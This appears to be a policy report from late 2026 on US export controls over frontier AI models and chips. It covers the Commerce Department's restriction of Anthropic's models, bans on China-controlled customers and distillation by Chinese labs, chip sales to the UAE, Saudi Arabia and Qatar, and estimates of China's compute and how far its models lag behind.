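In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on relations with Europe, argues that allies have learned that building on American AI leaves them exposed.

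Fear of Chinese and Russian spies had thus cut off people in friendly countries. Losing access also gave them a reason to prefer open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on the user's own computers.

The first people to regain access were mostly in the United States. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic, the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption was much easier to apply than the original order because Anthropic only had to check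 organisations against a list, rather than check every user's nationality.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

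No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, says the company dropped the case once access returned.

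The government can therefore try the same thing again. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. When asked in July what would happen if a company did not cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Bans by the companies themselves

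AI companies were turning away customers from some countries long before the order. Anthropic does not serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese firms got around this through subsidiaries abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company controlled by owners in such countries, wherever it operates.

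Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company from using Claude if firms based in unsupported regions own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. A Singapore start-up 60% owned by a Beijing company cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. A smaller stake may also count if it gives the owner control.

Anthropic's main reason for banning China-controlled firms is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also says that these firms could distil its models and compete with American companies, so the ban protects its business as well as national security. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible loss of revenue from the ban in the hundreds of millions. In December 2025 Anthropic's head of national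 security told the Senate that no other frontier company had such a rule (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

A company enforces these bans mainly by closing accounts, but it first has to find out who is behind them. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Most of the accounts may have looked normal on their own, so Anthropic would have had to notice a pattern across thousands of them.

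Stricter identity checks would make this harder. Banks already ask new customers for identity documents and ask companies to name their owners. But such checks would take time and lose AI companies customers, and someone who passes can still share the account.

### Distillation

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers useful answers, and a rival posing as a customer can use those answers to train its own model. The company can limit how many questions each account may ask, or look for accounts that ask similar questions in bulk. Both measures can also restrict or flag honest customers, such as a business with thousands of documents to process.

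Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026. The White House accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memo, and the State Department told diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

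China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* in PC Gamer. The embassy also said that China takes protecting intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports.

The agencies' boldest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. This needs more evidence than the claim that distillation took place. Account records can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not how much of its next model came from those answers and how much from its own research.

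Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Better detection would protect future models, but a rival would still have the answers it has already saved.

### Weights that anyone can download

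None of these limits on access work for open-weight models. The Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, reflected this by exempting weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreign buyers could download something better. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain weights once they are public.

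A developer can attach conditions to open weights but has little power to enforce them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military use, which Meta's licence forbids.

Restrictions on a closed model therefore matter most while no open model can do the same things. Rostoum expected Chinese models, many with weaker safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. Even a few months could give software makers time to repair flaws. The June order made that harder because, until the exemption, it kept Mythos 5 from the partners who were using it for defence.

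### Restricting Chinese models in the United States

American politicians have also tried to keep Chinese models out. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed a much broader bill that year to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics said the bill could make downloading a Chinese model a crime.

The risks depend on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the government could demand them. An American company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to China. It may still get censored answers or insecure code, but it can test for these before relying on the model.

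The government may have a firmer legal basis for restricting Chinese models than it had for the Anthropic order. A 2019 executive order lets it block information technology from foreign adversaries, and BIS used that power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the 2019 order a poor basis for restricting Fable 5 because the order was designed for imports, but a Chinese model is an import. However, the order rests on a law that protects trade in "informational materials", and someone might argue in court that published weights qualify.

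A ban on Chinese apps or on government use would be fairly easy to enforce, because officials can remove an app from phones and refuse to buy a product. A ban on the weights would be harder to enforce, because copies are already on American computers, including modified versions that people have renamed.

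## Why are some authoritarian states allowed to buy the chips?

The people of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia cannot vote their rulers out, yet the United States now presumes that it will approve both countries' purchases of advanced AI chips. Both monarchies are US military partners, have promised large investments and have agreed to keep the chips away from China. American officials who opposed the sales rarely mentioned how the buyers govern. They mostly feared that China would get the chips or use them remotely.

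### G42's break with Huawei

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that used to have close ties to Chinese firms. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to both countries since 2023 to stop China from getting them indirectly, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*.

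G42 tried to reassure Washington by promising to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Chinese companies, including Huawei, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The promise about Huawei made it possible for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

Congress was not convinced. That July, staff of the House China committee, then led by Republicans, planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials, but the UAE's ambassador intervened to stop the meetings, a committee spokesperson said in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*.

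### From the 2025 deals to licence-free chips

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE would get a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, and Democrats on a House committee put the number of chips at 500,000 (House Oversight Democrats (2026)). Nvidia planned to supply several hundred thousand more over five years to Humain, a new Saudi state company whose chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

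The chips took much longer to arrive. Some American officials did not want G42 to receive chips directly, Middle East Eye reported, and the Commerce Department first approved only American companies' projects in the UAE. In November 2025 the department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That many chips is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At the same ratio, the whole UAE campus would hold about 1.75 million.

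The UAE then got much better terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took it off two lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. BIS moved it to Country Group A:5, which contains close partners such as Britain and Australia. Under the new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence for advanced chips:

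- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. BIS kept this arrangement in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

G42 and Core42 will lose their privilege on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or they "become U.S. companies". Export control experts say they have never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). They don't know whether G42 could meet it by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake.

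| Date | Buyer | Advanced chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and Core42 | No limit in the rule |
| November 2026 | QAI, Qatar's state AI company | Up to 100,000 through 2028 |
| November 2026 | American companies' data centres in Qatar | Up to 200,000 through 2028 |

Saudi Arabia has not received the same upgrade, so Humain still needs licences. In October 2026, Humain agreed with Nvidia to develop sites for about 27,000 more chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 6,000 are due to start arriving this quarter, and the other 21,000 are planned from mid-2027 but still depend on final agreements. Even if all 27,000 are additional to the 35,000, Humain would have less than a sixth of the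 400,000 it expected to need within four years, a figure from Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*.

### What the United States gets

Supporters of the sales hope to keep the Gulf states dependent on American chips, which would let Washington ask for something in return. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee in February 2026 that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about its dealings with China (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

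Supporters also warn that Gulf states would turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refused to sell them chips. This threat is weak for now. Based on a forecast cited by the Hudson Institute, Huawei's entire 2026 output could not fill an order the size of Qatar's, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. The threat will become more serious if Chinese production grows.

The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion in investment, more than twice its annual economic output. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Senate Democrats called these pledges "illusory promises". The Commerce Department seems to have had doubts too, since it reportedly pressed the UAE to honor its pledges before approving the first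 chips.

The Gulf also has cheap energy and land. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with two years in the United States, according to a model by two of the analysts who wrote for Just Security. Many Americans don't want data centres near them. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres in November 2026.

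The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a military reason for the UAE's July upgrade. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule itself also cites trade, investment and the UAE's work on its own export controls, but does not discuss how the UAE's rulers govern.

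### Could China still use the chips?

China could benefit from the sales if someone smuggled the chips out of the Gulf or if Chinese companies rented them there. The Edge Singapore reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked in both the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China".

Senior officials loosened the controls against the advice of Commerce Department staff, according to Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian summary of a Politico investigation. The staff warned that outsiders could get into G42's systems and that the company used Huawei equipment and services. If the Huawei claim was correct, G42's break with Huawei was incomplete.

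The UAE has kept up other ties with China. Domino Theory reports that China's air force announced it would take part in joint training there in December 2025, weeks after the first chip approvals for G42.

The Commerce Department says it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the 2025 approvals, but it did not describe them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) is slightly more specific, mentioning rules on physical and remote access, and checks on customers' identities.

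G42 gave more detail about its own plans in February 2026, when it announced that it intended to track its chips cryptographically, verify who was using them and let American officials monitor its data centres. In late March, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 less than four months later.

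Just Security pointed out that this also removed the limits on remote access by China, which BIS had imposed through the licences. The November rule has since restored some of the protection. Legal 500 notes that the rule's limit on serving Chinese companies applies even to approved buyers in the UAE. An American supplier can send G42 100,000 chips for Emirati hospitals and banks without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows. The rule would be harder to enforce against a Chinese company that hid behind an Emirati owner.

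### What could the rulers do with the chips?

Amodei worries that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres. The UAE's rulers would have little need to seize G42's data centres, because their national security adviser already chairs the company. The country's armed forces can also buy their own chips.

Data centres run by American companies offer more protection. Two thirds of the chips for Qatar will go to such sites, where the operator can remotely close accounts and cut off software. But the local government controls the land, the electricity and the police. If an American developer stored a frontier model's weights there, anyone who took the servers and got past the encryption could run the model without the developer's permission. Turning G42 into an American company would not remove this risk, because its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

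Both governments jail critics, and AI could help them find more. G42 already gives some reason for concern. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed the UAE government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. Company records linked the app to G42. ToTok's founders denied the spying.

The Commerce Department's published conditions cover who can access the chips. They don't appear to stop an approved government agency from using the chips to search residents' messages. The July rule also makes it easier for the UAE government to buy items the United States controls for "crime control" reasons. That category exists partly to keep police equipment from governments that would use it to violate human rights.

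Advanced chips would probably help more with analyzing millions of conversations than with recognizing faces. It is unknown how much the UAE or Saudi Arabia uses them for either purpose.

### Data centres within range of Iran

Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war that began in February 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, according to Just Security. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again that month, after the April ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which G42 is building with OpenAI and Oracle.

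Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on 29 November, saying that if Trump resumed military action, Iran would strike American companies' data centres in the region and cause an economic crisis worse than the one that began in 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that Rezaei gave no evidence for this. About half of the world's data-centre market is likely to be in the United States by 2030, far from Iran's missiles, and the Gulf states would probably suffer most from such strikes.

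Even without a disaster on that scale, war makes the region less attractive to build in. The analysts at Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

Saudi Arabia faces a similar danger from the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Their attack on Riyadh's main airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, and the kingdom postponed its flagship investment conference.

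Protecting a data centre is harder than tracking a chip, because a data centre is a large building at a known address that needs a constant supply of electricity and cooling. Moving computing power to the Gulf makes the United States less dependent on the outcome of local planning disputes at home, but it also gives Iran another target to threaten.

### What do official critics object to?

Six objections by American officials and members of Congress between 2024 and 2026 give a rough idea of what worries them:

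| Who objected | Where they feared the technology would go |
|---|---|
| House China committee, July 2024 | China |
| Commerce Department staff, 2025 | China |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, a House Democrat, May 2025 | China |
| Senate Democrats, May 2025 | China and Russia |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren, August 2026 | China and Iran |
| Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, House Democrats, August 2026 | China |

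All six raised concerns about leakage to China. Krishnamoorthi's statement in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025) is typical. He supports spreading American AI around the world as long as it comes with strict security safeguards.

Senate Democrats, led by Chuck Schumer and Warren, called the 2025 deals "an immediate threat to U.S. national security" (Senate Democrats (2025)). They also complained that American companies were waiting years for the same hardware and that the deals would move technology and jobs abroad.

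In the two letters from August 2026, Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seven numbered questions (Senate Banking Committee (2026)), and Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked him six (Kamlager-Dove's office (2026)). Five of the 13 concern diversion or Chinese access. The other eight are mostly about how the department reached its decision and whether the president's family influenced it. None of the 13 is about what the UAE's rulers might do to their own people with the chips.

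Of these critics, Senator Jack Reed, who signed a separate statement in May 2025, came closest to addressing the buyers' form of government. His press release accused Trump of trying to "curry favor from several wealthy royal families" (Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Raise Alarm Over Trump’s Middle East AI Giveaway*), but the harm it named was to American security and the economy.

Republicans objected publicly less often, and their objections also concerned China. Some of Trump's own national security officials worried that Gulf computing power could benefit China's army.

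The count is small, and politicians tend to choose arguments they expect to work. In Washington, a warning about China probably wins more votes than one about Emirati dissidents, so some of these critics may care about repression without having raised it here. The Biden administration did cite human rights violations as one reason for its worldwide chip rule of January 2025.

### Regime type or alliance?

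The type of government does not decide who can buy chips. The Emirati company G42 does not need a licence, while most buyers in Brazil, where the people elect their president, now need one because of the risk of diversion.

Alliances with the United States explain more about who can buy the chips, but not everything. Thailand is a US treaty ally and now faces the same licence requirement as Brazil. Israel, one of Washington's closest military partners, did not get the UAE's upgrade. Even Chinese companies have received approvals for almost 880,000 older chips, while G42 and Humain were approved for 70,000 newer ones in November 2025. If each newer chip did the work of four older ones, the Chinese companies' total would still be about three times as large. Nvidia has since stopped its sales of the older chips to China.

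The risk of diversion does not fully explain which authoritarian states can buy the chips, either. Commerce staff considered the UAE the main route in the Middle East for leaks of sensitive American technology. Warren notes that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls.

The terms seem to depend most on what a government can offer Washington at the time. The UAE offered support in a war, a large investment pledge and some control over its ties with China.

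Sheikh Tahnoon's financial connection to the president's family may also have helped. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the sheikh bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had co-founded. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks put the Trump family's proceeds at about $187 million. The timing is a good reason for Congress to investigate, but it does not prove that the investment influenced the decision, and the administration also approved chips for Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

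Even someone who cares only about American security has reason to consider how a partner's rulers hold power, because a hostile government could replace them. In the 1970s the United States sold F-14 fighter jets to Iran, whose shah was an ally. After the revolution of 1979, the new Islamic Republic kept the jets and flew them for decades. AI chips go out of date much faster, and their owners depend on new software from abroad. But a hostile successor government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would still inherit the data centres, along with any model weights inside them.

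## Have the controls held back the states they target?

The chip controls have left China with far less compute than its companies want. They have probably also delayed its best AI models, but by months rather than years, and they have hardly limited police surveillance. Restricting a country's chips therefore does not necessarily change what its government can do with AI. Almost all the evidence concerns China, because Iran, Russia and North Korea have no frontier developers whose progress anyone could measure.

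### How much compute does China have?

Analysts usually count compute in "H100 equivalents", which compare a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's compute from the spring of 2026. The first is about 2.7 million, based on adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rented capacity. The second is 2.8 million, based on how much compute China's AI services need, though its author acknowledges a lot of guesswork.

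The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has a higher estimate. It puts China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report on the Russian trade site ServerNews. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, in Global Times, gives a lower figure of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, from a study by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. It may leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

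All these totals are small compared with American supply. Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 says that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The same figures appear in an earlier analysis by McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, where they belong to a deliberately generous scenario. McGuire helped to run the controls in the Biden White House, so an independent estimate is useful:

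| Estimate | Huawei chips made in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle scenario | 1 million | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, generous scenario | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4%, at most 6% | About 1% through 2028 with only Chinese-made memory |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and rates Huawei's newest chip at roughly half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the practical gap is probably larger.

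The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest depend on a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign memory stacks. Chinese firms built up this stockpile before the restrictions and will probably exhaust it this year. They had time to build it because the industry leaked the planned restrictions about five months early, according to Heim in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

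This is good evidence that controls on memory and chipmaking equipment restrict how much compute China can make, but China has other ways to get chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

About 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would have been about a third of the country's compute. The researchers approached the number from two directions:

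- **Chips that went missing.** Indictments and press investigations alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. The researchers allowed for false allegations and assumed that investigators detect roughly a quarter of smuggling, which gave about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the likely sales of each, and got about 700,000.

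The combined estimate has a wide 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. It also depends heavily on the alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed shipments, which make up about nine tenths of the diverted chips in the researchers' list. Both allegations were unproven when the report came out in April.

In the largest known failure of the controls, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. Heim estimates that this silicon gave China as much compute as about 1 million H100s.

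Renting compute became more important in 2026. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP forecast remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews gives the underlying figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents (22%) in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) in 2027. IFP made the forecast before the November rule on remote access.

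A later estimate in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth. Rented chips matter more than that suggests because they tend to be advanced and housed in large clusters. They make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, of the compute that could train the most advanced AI models.

The November rule's effect on rented compute will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that each ten percentage points of rented compute the rule blocks will put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six months in the article's title would require blocking more than half of the rented compute. The exemption for systems that only recommend content may be a gap in the rule. The operator of the two largest rental sites in Malaysia gets 69% of its revenue from one video company, probably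 TikTok's owner ByteDance, which could say that it uses the chips only to recommend videos.

Stricter enforcement has worked before. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some buyers may have rented servers in those two countries instead of importing them.

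### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. If a Chinese model released in July matches the best American model from the previous December, it is seven months behind. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

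Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's then-newest model about eight months behind the leading American models. The headline refers to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, and the newsletter Interconnects called it "a true frontier model" built with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

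The gap seems to have widened again since. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the autumn, so part of the apparent change may come from the new tests.

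Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep a model private for months before releasing it, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason. The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If American models improve twice as fast as before, being seven months behind means missing twice as much progress.

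### Why is the gap so small?

Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, counting what Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP thinks this should put American models about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, based on how models have improved with compute in the past. The measured gap is about six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

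Multiplying compute by 16 takes four doublings and is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. On that basis, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling and renting chips help China. IFP estimates that nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and a fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Without either, China would have a little over half its present compute, and its models would be about two and a half months further behind. The true effect could be larger, because rented chips are especially suitable for training. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell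 chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy.

IFP's figure for distillation is less certain than it looks. The think tank based it partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, but such evidence is scarce. The estimate also accounts for the entire difference between 13 months and six and a half, leaving no room for at least two other explanations.

Better engineering is one explanation for China's progress. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, described how Chinese companies save compute. Their models often use only a small part of the network for each word, and store numbers less precisely to simplify the arithmetic. Chan thinks distillation is a serious problem but does not fully explain the progress.

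It's also easier to follow than to lead. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and a company that knows something is possible will put more effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. ChinaTalk adds that a company can buy the same training data for much less if it waits a few months.

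American companies have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find workarounds. If distillation really saves Chinese developers six months, their models should soon fall further behind. But the November rule may have the same effect at the same time, which would make it hard to tell which was responsible.

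### What the government can do with its chips

Surveillance needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A typical face recognition program uses around 25 billion operations to turn a picture of a face into a code that it can compare with others. Doing this once for each of China's 1.4 billion people takes 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which one H100 at full speed could finish in about ten hours. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, takes almost 3 million times as many.

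Finding faces in live video takes more computing power, but ordinary chips can do it. By 2019, three years before the first broad chip controls, Chinese police had made the 28,023 purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied.

Reading people's messages requires language models, which use more compute, but China probably has enough. Its AI services processed about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in June 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. If a police system read 1,000 tokens a day from every person in the country, it would process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, or about 0.3% of that total. Obtaining the messages and acting on the results would be harder than finding the chips.

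The controls are more likely to limit uses that require very large numbers of AI systems at once. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not many copies of it. China might therefore train a model nearly as good as the best American one and still be unable to run the tens of millions of copies that Amodei imagines working on weapons and strategy. That is a military limit if such systems turn out to matter, but no public evidence shows how much it has affected China's army so far.

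Hacking needs fewer copies of a model, so the model's quality matters more. Chinese models appear to trail here too. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 performed well below the newest American models in cyber skills. Tom's Hardware also lists cybersecurity among the areas where recent Chinese models disappoint. Neither finding shows how much of that weakness comes from the shortage of chips.

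### China without controls

Nobody can observe what China would have achieved if the United States had kept selling it chips. Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't help much, because the controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT started a worldwide rush to buy AI chips. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

China's shortage also has causes other than the American controls. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200, and American officials called the number of Nvidia processors delivered since Washington cleared sales "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Chan adds that Chinese start-ups have much less money than their American rivals.

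McGuire estimates that if Nvidia had sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, the country would have gained more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these sales would have raised IFP's total from 4.6 million to 7.6 million. By IFP's reasoning, that would have brought Chinese models about two and a half months closer to the frontier, before any distillation. The two-and-a-half-month figure is rough because it assumes that AI developers would get their usual share of the chips. It also leaves out whatever Chinese companies might have learned from four years of unrestricted buying.

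Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power is hurting their companies. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

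These statements are more convincing than they would be from American officials, because Chinese companies have little to gain from praising American policy. Executives may still be using the controls to excuse delays, or hoping to persuade their government to allow more imports. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was much more confident in June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Since the November rule, Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

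Others think Chinese companies have adjusted to the chip shortage. Graylin, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis". These companies could still be slower than they would have been with more chips.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

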